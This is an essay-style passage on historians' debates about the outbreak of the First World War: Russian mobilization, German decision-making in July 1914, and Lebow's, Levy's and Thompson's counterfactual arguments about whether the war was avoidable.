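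The image of a single machine also understates how disorderly the planning was. Richard Hamilton, in *War Planning*, describes a murky and continuous process in which anxious, poorly informed people made last-minute reversals. At one point in the crisis, two groups of Italian leaders were preparing to carry out different plans. Germany and Austria-Hungary had not agreed in any detail on how to fight Russia together. When Moltke finally asked the Austrians to use their main strength against Russia instead of splitting it, they refused. Hamilton's description is weaker evidence that the German plan was flexible, because Moltke had dropped the only alternative in 1913. Hamilton also notes that every power except Italy began the war along the main lines it had planned.

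### Could Russia have mobilized against Austria alone?

Much of the dispute depends on whether Russia could put pressure on Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. The partial mobilization it announced on 29 July covered thirteen army corps in the districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. Sazonov hoped it would show Austria-Hungary that Russia was serious without provoking Germany.

The Tsar's generals disliked the idea of mobilizing only against Austria. According to a summary of the historian James Joll's book in The New York Review of Books, military advisers told the government that this was not possible and that Russia must mobilize along its whole western border. The Warsaw district, in Russian Poland, was one difficulty because it bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia would need the troops there in a war with Austria, but calling them up would alarm Berlin. The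 staff also had no proper schedule for a partial mobilization, and feared that starting one would disrupt the trains and the call-up of reservists if they later had to mobilize fully. The generals may have exaggerated, since they wanted general mobilization anyway. But even if a partial mobilization was possible, they could still object that it would delay them in a war they already expected.

Russia's partial mobilization also carried political risks. On 27 July Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had told foreign diplomats that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south. But the Austrians had mobilized only eight corps, about half their army, intended for Serbia. Once thirteen Russian corps were assembling behind them, they would probably have to mobilize the rest, and Germany might then have to support them. Moltke explained this sequence to Bethmann on 29 July,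 adding that if Austria and Germany both mobilized, France would inevitably come in.

The Germans contradicted themselves about partial mobilization within two days, and Sazonov could reasonably have been confused. This is an exception to Trachtenberg's picture of well-informed leaders. But when Russia partially mobilized, Germany did not mobilize in reply. Bethmann instead pressed Vienna to negotiate. Partial mobilization, which the Russian generals considered unworkable, came closer than anything else Russia did to achieving what Sazonov wanted.

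### What the Germans could see, 24 to 28 July

On 24 and 25 July, before Austria-Hungary had attacked, Russia's ministers decided to support Serbia even if it meant war. The most influential of them wanted to show Germany that Russia would make no more concessions. They also approved pre-mobilization measures for all of European Russia, including the districts facing Germany. These allowed the army to bring troops back from summer camps, cancel leave and put its frontier posts and fortresses on alert.

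These measures used up part of the few weeks on which the German plan depended. Trachtenberg thinks this was their purpose, and he infers that the Russians knew the measures were dangerous from their attempts to keep them secret. Secrecy alone is weak evidence, since armies hide most of what they do. A Russian document of November 1912 is better evidence, because it recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy's fears while preparations went forward. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French advised the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace while continuing them.

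General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, wrote after the war that "the war was already a decided thing" once the ministers had met on 24 July. Trachtenberg thinks this is perhaps too extreme, and Sazonov's behaviour supports that view. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should "build a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary and find a way to teach Serbia the lesson it deserved without taking its sovereignty. The same day he told his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any French advice to be moderate. He may have been sincere about the bridge or buying time for the army. Until the shooting started, nothing Russia had done prevented him from choosing either course.

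The secrecy failed. In *War Premeditated?* (1976), Ulrich Trumpener reconstructed what German army intelligence knew in July 1914, using the unpublished history that one of its officers wrote after the war. In the last week of the month, the service sent "tension travellers" into Russia, people with an ordinary reason to be on a train who could report troop movements along the line. One was an executive of Pyrene, a London company. Another went to Warsaw and back twice, and on his second return reported seeing many troop trains heading from Kiev towards the Austrian border. A resident agent in Ukraine cabled that an infantry division had left Poltava for Kiev.

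From 27 July the General Staff in Berlin compiled these reports into a summary every afternoon. The first summary was wrong about the most important point. It said that Russia had already ordered mobilization in the Kiev and Odessa districts, which Russia did not announce until two days later. The mistake came mainly from the German military attaché in St Petersburg, who evidently took thorough preparation for mobilization to be mobilization itself. Trumpener does not blame him much, because the French attaché, who was on Russia's side, made the same mistake.

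By 30 July the summary listed places where Russia had reportedly imposed martial law. They included Kovno, Grodno, Riga and Libau, which are in the north, towards Germany and the Baltic coast, and far from Austria-Hungary. That morning General von François, who commanded an army corps in East Prussia, returned from a ride along the border and sent his wife a coded telegram saying that the "music" was about to start.

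Fischer had attributed the German generals' impatience simply to eagerness to start the war on schedule. Trumpener's evidence suggests that they were also responding to what they were learning about Russia. On 28 July Moltke told Bethmann in a memorandum that Germany's military situation was "becoming from day to day more unfavorable" and that the consequences could be disastrous if its opponents went on preparing at their leisure. The memorandum is consistent with Moltke having wanted war all along, as he probably did. But Bethmann did not want a general war at that point, and he had to take the argument seriously because it was true.

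It also made clear to Bethmann where the next steps would lead. He could still order the first German preparations, warn Russia to stop, or press Austria-Hungary to settle. Over the next two days he tried the warning and the pressure, and held off on the preparations.

### The night of 29 July

On 29 July the German chancellor, Bethmann, warned the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, that if Russia went any further with its military measures, Germany would have to mobilize, and a European war could then hardly be prevented. *The First World War* calls the message almost an ultimatum. The warning is also strong evidence for Trachtenberg, because Sazonov received it a full day before Russia ordered general mobilization.

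That day Bethmann learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. In the evening he learned that Grey had told the German ambassador in London that Britain would probably not stay out of a war that involved France. Grey had also said that if the Austrians accepted mediation, he could get them every possible satisfaction, and Serbia would be punished with Russia's consent.

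At about three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann telegraphed Vienna that he refused to let Austria-Hungary drag Germany "wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world war. After urging the Austrians on for three weeks, he now demanded that they negotiate. Trachtenberg finds it strange that Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers*, the best-known recent book on the crisis, leaves this episode out.

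Trachtenberg thinks the Russian partial mobilization changed Bethmann's mind. The Germans had held to localization for so long because they thought the Russians were bluffing. On 18 July a senior official in the German Foreign Office had said that Russia liked to threaten with its sword but not to draw it for others, but on 29 July Russia began to mobilize. Many historians give more weight to the British warning. *The First World War* says that the warning destroyed the main assumption behind German and Austrian policy. One of the telegrams Bethmann sent to Vienna on the night of 29 July passed on the ambassador's report of what Grey had said.

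News of the British warning and the Russian mobilization arrived within hours of each other, so we cannot tell from the telegrams how much each mattered. The answer affects the whole argument about mobilization. If the British warning was enough, a diplomat could have persuaded Germany to negotiate a week earlier, without any military move. If it took the Russian mobilization, governments needed a dangerous military step to make Germany negotiate, and any negotiations would have started under the threat of war. Bethmann's earlier behaviour suggests that both were necessary. He had counted on Russia backing down and Britain staying out, and he might have kept going if only one of these hopes had failed.

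### The last choices, 30 July to 1 August

Tsar Nicholas had cancelled general mobilization on the evening of 29 July after a telegram from the Kaiser, but on the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov persuaded him to order it again. According to Russian accounts, Nicholas said he was being asked to send thousands of men to their deaths, so he evidently did not think of the order as a precaution.

The Tsar could have refused to order general mobilization. Germany had not mobilized, and Russia's partial mobilization was under way and might still work. Sazonov argued that war had become unavoidable and that Russia would suffer if it entered half-prepared. He believed this partly because Germany had let him see only part of its diplomacy. He had received Bethmann's threatening message of the day before but had not seen the telegrams to Vienna. The Russian leaders knew that general mobilization would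 bring Germany in, but they did not know how close Germany had come to changing sides in the dispute over Serbia.

Bethmann's behaviour on 30 July is harder to explain. That evening he sent Vienna another telegram urging it to accept mediation, but he suspended the telegram before midnight, saying that the General Staff had reported Russian preparations that required a quick decision. Meanwhile Moltke was privately urging the Austrians to mobilize against Russia at once. Berchtold, the Austrian foreign minister, compared Bethmann's messages with Moltke's and asked who was in charge in Berlin.

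This is about the best documentary evidence that the generals took over, but Trachtenberg rejects that reading even here. He thinks Bethmann still had the authority to insist on a settlement but stopped using it. Some evidence supports him, because the generals had wanted for at least a day to begin preparing for mobilization and Bethmann had made them wait. But Moltke was conducting his own foreign policy that night and undermining the chancellor's at a critical moment. Bethmann seems to have given up control when Moltke was already taking it.

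Trumpener found that some people in Berlin were sceptical at first when news of the Russian general mobilization arrived on the morning of 31 July, though the corps commanders on the eastern border were not surprised. That day Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop all military measures. The Tsar replied to the Kaiser that stopping was technically impossible, but promised that his troops would take no provocative action while the talks with Austria-Hungary continued.

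The Tsar was offering a pause that Russian mobilization allowed but German mobilization did not. His promise may well have been honest, and a German government with a different war plan could have tested it. Under the plan it had, Germany would lose a day of its head start for every day it waited on his word. It could still have waited another day or two, but its leaders ordered mobilization and declared war on 1 August, before the Russians had crossed the border.

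Also on 31 July, Grey made his strongest offer. He would support any reasonable proposal Germany put forward, and he would tell France and Russia that if they rejected it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences". Albertini thought the offer would have been decisive six or seven days earlier. Berlin had probably heard about the Russian mobilization before Grey drafted his telegram.

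### "Largely correct"

The sequence of events suggests another version of the timetable argument, one that does not assume anyone was ignorant of what mobilization meant. By 30 July Bethmann was pressing Vienna, Grey was offering terms, and Sazonov had spoken of a "golden bridge". The powers seemed to be moving towards an agreement when Russia's general mobilization cut their efforts short.

In 2017 Trachtenberg called this "a powerful argument" and "largely correct", but added that the powers were moving towards a settlement only because war had become a real danger. Bethmann had shown no interest in a compromise while he thought Russia was bluffing, and he stopped thinking so when Russia began to mobilize. Military preparations had therefore done a good deal to start the negotiations, and it is a mistake to see those preparations only as an interruption.

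Economists would call this a problem of endogeneity, which means that the supposed cause, Russia's military measures, is not independent of the negotiations it acted on. Without those measures, the negotiations might not have happened at all.

Trachtenberg explains why by looking at how threats work. To convince an opponent that it is not bluffing, a government has to take a risk that a bluffer would avoid. Mobilizing thirteen corps is convincing for that reason. But it also shows the opponent how hostile the government is. The opponent may decide to compromise while there is time, or conclude that it will have to fight sooner or later and had better do so before its position gets worse. Bethmann was drawn to both responses on the night of 29 July, and no one could have known beforehand which he would choose. Trachtenberg thinks the story "could easily have been different" if the Russians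 had mobilized more slowly or the British had moved faster.

This view leaves room for chance, but it challenges the idea that more restraint was all that was needed. If Russia had taken no military action, Germany might have gone on supporting a local war against Serbia. Russia needed to do enough to be believed and then stop. The pre-mobilization measures and the partial mobilization were arguably enough. The general mobilization of 30 July added little to Russia's credibility, since Bethmann had already changed course, and made it impossible for Germany to wait.

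Schuker and Copeland replied to the essay in the same forum, and they think it gives the Russian measures too much weight. In their view, Germany was set on going ahead in any case, and Bethmann held the generals back mainly so that Russia would look like the aggressor. Copeland therefore considers the exact order of the mobilizations a distraction. German leaders did care about looking innocent, as everyone else did, but that does not explain Bethmann's night telegram to Vienna.

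### Leaders who understood and were still under pressure

The political scientists Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated the original article with Trachtenberg in *International Security* in 1991, under the title "Mobilization and Inadvertence in the July Crisis". Some of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "inadvertence". In early July the German leaders did not expect a European war, but by 1 August they had knowingly ordered one. People who call the war inadvertent are often thinking of what the leaders expected in early July, while Trachtenberg was thinking of the later decision. If the word means only that a government ended up in a war it had not intended when the crisis began, his evidence about what leaders knew on 30 July does not refute the claim that the war was inadvertent.

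Two other objections do not depend on definitions. One is that leaders can understand how little time they have and still not have enough. Germany declared war only a day and a half after learning of Russia's general mobilization. In that time, Vienna would have had to agree to terms it had avoided discussing for a month, and Russia would have had to accept them, by coded telegram. It is hard to see how any leaders could have done it. Trachtenberg can fairly answer that they knew the time would be short and should have started sooner. That criticism applies well to Bethmann but less well to Grey, who had been proposing a conference for days and could not make the others attend.

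The other objection is that knowing about the danger does not remove the pressure to move first, and may increase it. Van Evera argues that the pressure was strong because of a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European soldiers and politicians that attackers had the advantage, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. If attacking is easy, a small lead in mobilization may let one side conquer much territory, so each side has a strong reason to start early and to hide what it is doing. He classes the Russian mobilizations as attempts to forestall mobilization by the other side.

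Trachtenberg's own evidence supports much of this. The Russians prepared in secret to reduce the head start they knew Germany was relying on. The German generals then demanded action because they understood what the Russians were doing. Trachtenberg has shown that the leaders were not deceived about the danger, but the danger was still there, and their knowledge of it helped escalate the crisis.

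But the advantage of moving first was smaller than this account implies. Van Evera says that its size depends on how secretly a government can act, how much moving first would change the balance of forces, and how much territory the government could then take or hold. If secrecy is impossible, there is no advantage. By 27 July German intelligence was receiving reports from the Russian railways, and was if anything too quick to believe that mobilization had begun. Secrecy could gain Russia a few days at most.

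Governments were also willing to give up some of the advantage of moving first for political reasons. Mulligan finds that in the last days leaders cared more about looking like the defender than about the military benefit of a sudden strike, and he cites Poincaré's decision to keep French troops back from the border. According to notes of the French cabinet meeting on 30 July, the ministers wanted to "let the Germans put themselves in the wrong". When Germany declared war on 3 August, Poincaré wrote that no declaration of war had ever been received with such satisfaction. Germany, which was under the greatest time pressure, let Russia order general mobilization first. None of these governments gave up more than a few kilometres or a couple of days. The pressure to move first was real, but leaders could resist it for about as long as they thought the political benefit justified the delay.

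The claim that leaders could no longer stop once the armies mobilized, one of the four claims about inevitability, holds only in a much narrower form. Russia could have stopped after its partial mobilization, and Austria-Hungary had time to redirect its army. After the Russian general mobilization, a German government that wanted to keep its war plan had perhaps two or three days before it had to attack or accept a much worse position. No German leader could have removed this severe constraint in the last days of July. But it came from having a single war plan, and in the years before the war a chancellor could have insisted on keeping an army able to mobilize and wait.

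## Richard Ned Lebow, counterfactuals and the role of chance

By the last days of July 1914, Europe's leaders had very few options left. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow is interested in how easily they might never have reached that point. He thinks that if Franz Ferdinand had left Sarajevo alive, there would have been no war that summer, and that after about three more years of peace a general war would have become much less likely. He makes the case in "Contingency, catalysts and nonlinear change", a chapter in Goertz and Levy's edited volume, and in a book for general readers, *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* (2014).

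Lebow accepts that Europe was prone to war. He disagrees with scholars such as the British historian F. H. Hinsley, who held that if Sarajevo had not led to a great war, some other crisis soon would have. Lebow thinks the underlying causes usually cited, such as alliances and nationalism, only made a war possible.

### Three governments in trouble at once

Lebow traces the war to three chains of events, in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg. German generals believed they would soon be unable to defeat France and Russia one after the other. In Vienna, Serbia's growth and Russian efforts to build an alliance of Balkan states led influential people to see war with Serbia as a way to hold the empire together. Russia's leaders had been through defeat by Japan, the revolution of 1905 and a humiliating retreat over Bosnia in 1909, and they feared the consequences of another retreat, both at home and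 abroad.

He compares this to a house fire. The owners leave a candle burning on a window sill and go out. A draught from a badly fitting window blows the curtain into the flame, and the smoke alarm has a dead battery. The house burns down only because all of this happens on the same evening, and fixing any one of the faults would have saved it.

Lebow thinks it was largely a coincidence that Germany and Austria-Hungary were in their worst positions at the same time. Germany feared Russia because Russian industry was growing and French investors were lending Russia money. Austria-Hungary was in trouble because Ottoman power in the Balkans had collapsed. Italy had hastened that collapse in September 1911 by invading Tripoli, which many Italians opposed. Without the invasion, Lebow argues, the Balkan Wars would not have followed when they did, and Serbia would have become a threat later or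 not at all. If the Balkan Wars had come a few years earlier, Germany would not yet have feared Russia enough to urge Austria-Hungary on. He thinks a difference of two years would have prevented the war.

Lebow gives as much weight to what the leaders believed as to their circumstances. He borrows the term "gestalt shift" from psychology for a sudden change in how a person sees a whole situation. Russia's leaders went through one in 1909, when having to back down made them resolve not to do so again, and the Austrians and Germans went through theirs in 1913 and 1914. None of them noticed the change in the others. Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg still expected Russia to give way because it had done so in 1909. Similarly, France helped pay for Russian railways in the hope of making Germany more cautious, but German generals concluded that they should fight before the lines were finished.

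The three chains are less separate than Lebow's argument requires. Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908 belongs to both the Austrian and the Russian chain. Lebow also says that Germany took its risk partly because its main ally seemed to be failing, so Austria-Hungary's troubles helped cause Germany's. Problems that worsen one another are more likely to become acute at the same time. Still, the Ottoman collapse did not have to come just as Russia was rearming, and that timing does look like chance.

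### Sarajevo as more than a pretext

In February 1965, after the Vietcong attacked an American barracks at Pleiku in South Vietnam, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy used the attack to argue for bombing the North. He later admitted that he thought of Pleikus as streetcars, because he could count on another coming along. Many theories of war similarly treat the Sarajevo murders as a trigger that another incident would have replaced. Lebow thinks the murders had several effects that another incident probably would not have had.

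Lebow suggests that the Sarajevo murders may have mattered most as a challenge to Austria-Hungary itself. Before then, in June 1914, Berchtold was starting a diplomatic campaign to regain influence in the Balkans, and Lebow finds no talk of war. After the murders, officials argued that failing to retaliate would ruin the empire's standing as a great power and embolden its enemies.

The assassination also removed Franz Ferdinand from the discussions in Vienna. The archduke had warned that a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia would end with the overthrow of the Romanovs, the Habsburgs or both. He also wanted peace because he planned to remake the empire when he came to the throne. The historian Samuel Williamson suggested a variation in which the assassin kills Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, and the archduke survives. Vienna would then have lost a supporter of war and kept the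 most powerful opponent of war. Franz Ferdinand and Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, usually opposed each other, so their agreement against war would have carried weight. Lebow thinks Berchtold and the old emperor would probably have followed them, and that nobody would have gone to Berlin to ask for help with a war.

In Berlin, too, the murders changed the mood. Wilhelm had spent time with the archduke two weeks earlier and took the killing personally. Bethmann believed he could not fight without the support of the Social Democrats, who had the largest working-class following in Europe. In February 1913 Moltke had warned Conrad that the German public would not back a war that Austria-Hungary provoked against an opponent who seemed ready to compromise, but after Sarajevo Austria-Hungary was the injured party.

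Lebow's last point is that neither Wilhelm nor Bethmann could have brought himself to start a European war openly. In early July 1914 the Austrian envoys asked them only for support if Russia interfered, and by the time war was close, the two men could tell themselves that Russia was to blame.

The point about the archduke's death is the hardest to answer, because another Serbian outrage might have challenged Austria-Hungary's standing, but hardly any would also have killed him. The point about the Social Democrats is weaker. They disliked Russia long before Sarajevo and supported the war believing that Russia was the aggressor, so another crisis in which Russia mobilized first might have persuaded them just as well. Lebow says only that the murders may have changed Bethmann's mind about risking war.

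### What makes a counterfactual worth taking seriously

Lebow (2009) points out in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that any claim about causes already contains a counterfactual. Even the historians who regard counterfactuals as a parlour game therefore rely on them when they explain causes. Historians can still prefer good counterfactuals to bad ones.

A good counterfactual starts with a small change that was possible given the people, customs and technology of the time. Lebow calls this a "minimal rewrite". Yoav Tenembaum, who teaches diplomacy at Tel Aviv University, distinguishes counterfactual history from science fiction in an article for the American Historical Association (2015). Asking what would have happened if Princip had failed is counterfactual history, while imagining that a meteorite landed on him just before he fired is science fiction.

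Lebow finds many small changes that would have kept the archduke alive. Princip could have obeyed an order from Belgrade to call off the attack. The evening before, the archduke's chamberlain urged him to cancel the visit, but one of General Potiorek's aides persuaded him to go ahead because cancelling would have been a rebuke to Potiorek. The leading car should have carried six trained security officers, but their chief drove off with three local policemen instead. The Washington Times (2014) lists others from Lebow's book, including a jammed pistol and a driver who keeps going after the wrong turning. Almost any departure from what happened would have saved the archduke, so the argument doesn't depend on a single unlikely accident, whose importance a historian might doubt.

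The historian must also trace the path from the small change to the different outcome. Each step has to be plausible, and each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story needs five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 3 per cent. The path from a missed shot to no war in August 1914 is short. For peace to last until 1917, Europe would also have to get through every other incident, and the German army would have to accept that its war plan no longer worked. A peaceful twentieth century would need many more steps.

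A small change can also have side effects. If Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo, Austrian politics would have changed too, because he would have become emperor when Franz Joseph died in 1916. He hoped to reduce Hungary's power, and Lebow thinks his reforms could have raised the prospect of civil war.

Finally, a different sequence of events may lead to the same outcome. An army that calls off an attack on Monday may still attack on Thursday. Most of Lebow's critics accept that the assassination plot could easily have failed, but argue that a general war would have come anyway.

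Lebow suspects that hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more probable once we know it happened, makes scholars too ready to see great events as inevitable. He and Richard Herrmann interviewed many of the American, Soviet and European officials who had helped end the Cold War. Nearly all believed that it had to end when and how it did. Yet they also explained how easily arms control or German unification could have failed without their own skill and connections, and they struggled to reconcile the two beliefs when pressed. Lebow adds that scholars make their names by proposing new causes for great events. Since they can seldom dismiss the old ones entirely, the causes accumulate until the event seems unavoidable.

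This may well explain why people overestimate how inevitable the war was, but it does not establish how likely the war was. A vivid story about a wrong turning can also mislead people by making chance seem more important than it was.

### Three more years of peace

Lebow opens his 2014 book with the chances that saved his life. In 1942, when he was a baby, his mother handed him to a French policeman as guards pushed her onto a train to Auschwitz. He then describes a Europe in which the archduke survives. According to *What if World War I had never happened*, a review in The Forward that finds the argument persuasive, he thinks the leaders' willingness to risk war would probably have faded within several years, because Russia would have caught up with Germany and Austria-Hungary by 1917. Kirkus Reviews gives the period as "a mere three years more".

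His earlier chapter explains how this would have worked. By 1917, on the German General Staff's own figures, the army could no longer hope to defeat France and then turn on Russia. It had no money for many more troops. A direct attack on the French fortresses had little chance of succeeding, and the Russians could retreat into their vast interior. Lebow concludes that Moltke, or more likely his successor, would have had to plan to defend both frontiers. Generals who plan to defend have much less reason to strike first, and Lebow thinks the German generals might even have become a force for peace.

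Lebow believes a defensive plan would have served Germany better in 1914 too. He thinks Britain would have stayed neutral if Germany had not invaded Belgium, and the French army would have exhausted itself attacking strong positions in Alsace. This is a reasonable judgement, but the German generals could have reached it themselves and did not. Some of them doubted that the Schlieffen Plan would succeed but kept it because they were committed to the offensive. Lebow's argument requires the army's leaders to think more clearly in 1917, when they would also have been more frightened.

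He also expects the other empires would have been too busy to fight. Russia might have had its revolution without a war, and a conflict between Franz Ferdinand and the Hungarians could have left Austria-Hungary unable to attack Serbia. But a civil war there would have been dangerous in itself. Schroeder thought the empire's collapse would have had revolutionary consequences for the whole continent, and the neighbours might well have intervened.

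Lebow imagines two versions of a world without the war, one better than the other. In the better one, Germany becomes more democratic, Hitler never comes to power, and there is no Holocaust. In the worse one, according to New York Journal of Books' *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Britain and Germany spend decades in a cold war that might still end in fighting.

The historian Richard J. Evans (2014), in a review of *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, objects that the assassination was not wholly a matter of chance. It came out of Balkan nationalism and a long conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which would have continued, and perhaps got worse, if the archduke had lived. Evans thinks individual lives depend on luck much more than the larger events around them do. He also complains that counterfactual historians invoke chance once and then become rigid determinists, as if a single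 change must lead to a series of consequences.

Lebow offers two opposite futures to avoid claiming that either had to happen, so the complaint about determinism does not quite fit him. Evans also criticizes this variety and calls the procedure arbitrary. That criticism is fair for the distant futures, because evidence from 1914 cannot show what Germany would have been like in 1950. It is much less fair to the claim that there would have been no war in August 1914. Evans's point about the conflict with Serbia is stronger, because Lebow has to explain why the next quarrel would also have ended without a general war.

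### Why it mattered what Berlin expected of Britain

Jack Levy wrote the chapter before Lebow's in Goertz and Levy. Like Copeland, he tries to work out which outcomes each government preferred, but he also includes Britain. He considers a negotiated peace, with large but not unlimited Serbian concessions, and the three possible wars Bethmann had in mind: local, continental and, if Britain joined, a world war.

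| | Best | 2nd | 3rd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Germany | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Russia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| France | Negotiated peace | Local war | World war | Continental war |
| Britain | Negotiated peace | Local war | World war? | Continental war? |
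| Serbia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |

The question marks are there because Grey wanted to join a continental war and many in the cabinet did not. Levy thinks Britain had no settled preference until the end of the crisis.

All six governments preferred a negotiated peace to a world war. Levy explains the war that followed as the result of a series of choices. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia because, as long as it had German support, it preferred even a continental war to a settlement that left Serbian influence intact. Russia intervened because its worst outcome was a local war in which Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia. France followed Russia to save their alliance. Germany then invaded France through Belgium, and Britain entered the war. Austria-Hungary and Germany, which had started the process, ended up with the outcome they liked least.

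The ranking also shows why Levy thinks German confidence in British neutrality was a necessary condition for the war. If Bethmann was certain that Britain would stay out, he could expect backing Austria-Hungary to bring a local war, or a continental war if Russia intervened. He preferred either to a negotiated peace, so he could promise his support without knowing what Russia would do. If he was certain instead that Britain would fight beside France, his promise would lead to the outcome he most feared if Russia intervened, and he would do better to restrain his ally.

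This still works if Germany most wanted a continental war, as Fischer's followers believe, but not if it preferred a negotiated peace, as some who think the war was inadvertent maintain. In that case Bethmann would also have had to feel confident about Russia.

Levy uses "neutrality" to mean only that Britain would stay out during the early part of a German attack on France. Some German soldiers expected Britain to fight but thought it would arrive too late to matter. In May 1914 Moltke complained that "our people" were still waiting for a British promise to stay out, and predicted that it would never come.

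Levy's best evidence is what happened when Germany's civilian leaders stopped believing in British neutrality. News of Russia's partial mobilization and Grey's warning both reached Bethmann on 29 July, so the timing alone does not show which changed his mind. Levy compares the wording of the telegrams Bethmann sent to Vienna that night. When Bethmann first mentioned the Russian measures, he said they were far from meaning war, and he still wanted to put the blame on Russia. It was only after the news from London that he dropped the subject of blame, wrote about avoiding a world war and hinted that Germany might abandon its ally. This makes it more likely that the British warning was decisive, though he might have taken it less calmly if Russia had not already begun to mobilize.

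But this evidence comes from the end of July, and Levy also wants to explain the blank cheque of 5 July, when German leaders thought Russia would probably stay out. If they had been sure, they could have promised support whatever they expected from Britain, because Britain would not have joined a local war. They were not sure, so British neutrality mattered, but how much depends on how likely they thought Russia was to intervene and how much worse they considered a world war. Levy admits it is hard to establish how strongly different German leaders dreaded a world war. His claim is therefore more secure for the last week of the crisis than for the first.

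It was reasonable for the Germans to be uncertain about Britain. General Joffre, the French chief of staff, did not count on British help in his war plan, and Sazonov told the Russian ministers on 24 July that nobody knew what Britain would do. The British did not know either. On 27 July five members of the cabinet said they would resign if it decided to fight for France.

Levy thinks that an informal warning from Grey before the ultimatum of 23 July, or perhaps as late as the 27th, would have made Germany restrain Austria-Hungary and averted war "at least for a time". He and Lebow therefore agree that Europe could have avoided war in August 1914, but they disagree about what would have followed.

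### Another pretext or another spark

Levy finds most of Lebow's analysis compelling, and he agrees that by 1917 Germany could no longer have planned to defeat its two enemies in turn. But he thinks Moltke and other German leaders would have agreed too, and so would have had a strong reason to go to war before then. He expects they would have found another pretext. According to the American Historical Association article, when someone asked Princip in prison how he felt about causing so many deaths, he too said that Germany would have found another excuse.

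Levy's argument has the advantage of explaining why the war came in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis, since the pressure to fight Russia increased as the deadline approached. It also implies that Lebow's three years would have been the most dangerous, with the temptation to fight greatest in 1915 and 1916.

But finding a pretext may have been harder than Levy suggests. The crisis would have had to involve Austria-Hungary deeply enough that it could not leave Germany to fight alone. Russia would have had to look like the aggressor, so that the Social Democrats would support the war and Britain might stay out of it. With Franz Ferdinand alive in Vienna, Germany would have had trouble getting even the Austrians to join. Lebow quotes Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the German foreign secretary, who said in 1910 that if Germany did not conjure up a war, nobody else would. Lebow takes this to mean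 that no other power was looking for one. But if Levy is right about Germany, that hardly matters, because one government could start a war without the others wanting it.

William Thompson, in the chapter that follows Lebow's in Goertz and Levy, thinks other people would have provided the triggers. His example is Britain's war against Spain, which began in 1739. Captain Jenkins had brought his severed ear to Parliament in a pickle jar as evidence of Spanish cruelty, and the ear helped overcome the government's reluctance to fight. Thompson doubts that Britain would have stayed at peace if Jenkins had kept his ear, because some British leaders already wanted a larger share of Spain's Caribbean empire.

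Thompson counts 38 rivalries between states around the world in 1913 and treats five of them as central to the war: Austria-Hungary with Serbia and with Russia, and Germany with Russia, France and Britain. He borrows the idea of "tight coupling" from Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated systems such as nuclear reactors. The parts of a tightly coupled system have no slack between them, so a failure in one quickly disturbs the rest. Anything Austria-Hungary did to Serbia affected Russia, and anything Germany did to France affected Britain and Russia. The alliance between France and Russia linked the two groups. Thompson concludes that a war starting in almost any of the five rivalries might have grown into much the same war.

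Tight coupling explains very well how a war could spread, but less well how one would start. Thompson himself thinks that neither Serbia nor Russia was likely to attack Austria-Hungary, and that the rivalry between Britain and Germany may have been easing. He says Austria-Hungary needed a reason to attack Serbia and encouragement from Germany. These are close to Lebow's conditions, so Europe probably had fewer possible triggers for war than rivalries.

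Thompson's better objection to the method is that nobody can tell from one war whether the trigger mattered. Researchers would have to compare many tense situations and see whether wars usually follow when the underlying conditions are present. Lebow anticipated this objection, pointing out that some of the peaceful cases may have had the conditions for war but no suitable trigger. Researchers would wrongly count those cases as evidence that the conditions were harmless. Thompson could reply that the conditions should still show an effect across enough cases, but there have been too few world wars to test this.

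### How the risk adds up

The invented figures below illustrate what kind of disagreement this is. Suppose that every international crisis carries the same chance *p* of general war, and that the result of one crisis does not affect the next. The chance of at least one general war in *n* crises is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of general war in each crisis | After one crisis | After three | After ten |
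|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30 per cent | 30% | 66% | 97% |

Ten crises that each carry a 10 per cent chance of general war give almost the same overall chance, about 65 per cent, as three crises at 30 per cent each. Two historians could therefore agree on how likely war was overall, even if one thought leaders usually managed crises well and the other thought each crisis was very dangerous. Showing that Europe could easily have avoided war in July 1914 establishes only that the chance of war in that crisis was well below 100 per cent.

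Levy believes each crisis carried a high risk of war and that Germany could create a crisis if none arrived. Thompson expects the rivalries would have kept producing them. Lebow thinks the danger would have lasted only about three more years, so Europe would have had fewer crises to survive. Europe had four major crises in the nine years before 1914, and at that rate three more years would have brought one or two. If each crisis carried a 10 per cent risk of war, the total risk from two would be 19 per cent, and at 30 per cent each it would be 51 per cent. But Lebow also notes that Austria-Hungary considered war with Serbia three times between December 1912 and October 1913. At that pace, three years could have brought nine confrontations, and even at 10 per cent each the total risk would be 61 per cent.

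The risk was probably not constant either. If Levy is right, it would have risen as 1917 approached. If three successive crises carried a 10, 30 and 50 per cent risk of war, the chance of war in at least one of them would be 69 per cent, and the last crisis would account for nearly half of that. Thompson cites research showing that each clash between the same two rivals makes war more likely in the next one, which would also raise the figures.

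Even the three-year period is open to dispute. By 1917 Germany would have lost its best opportunity for a preventive war, but Russia would have had a stronger army and the same determination not to back down. Lebow says Russian leaders did not want war and expects that Germany's opponents would have had good reasons not to attack it. But if a stronger Russia had supported Serbia more boldly, the calculation would also have to include the crises after 1917.

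## Was a general war improbable before July 1914?

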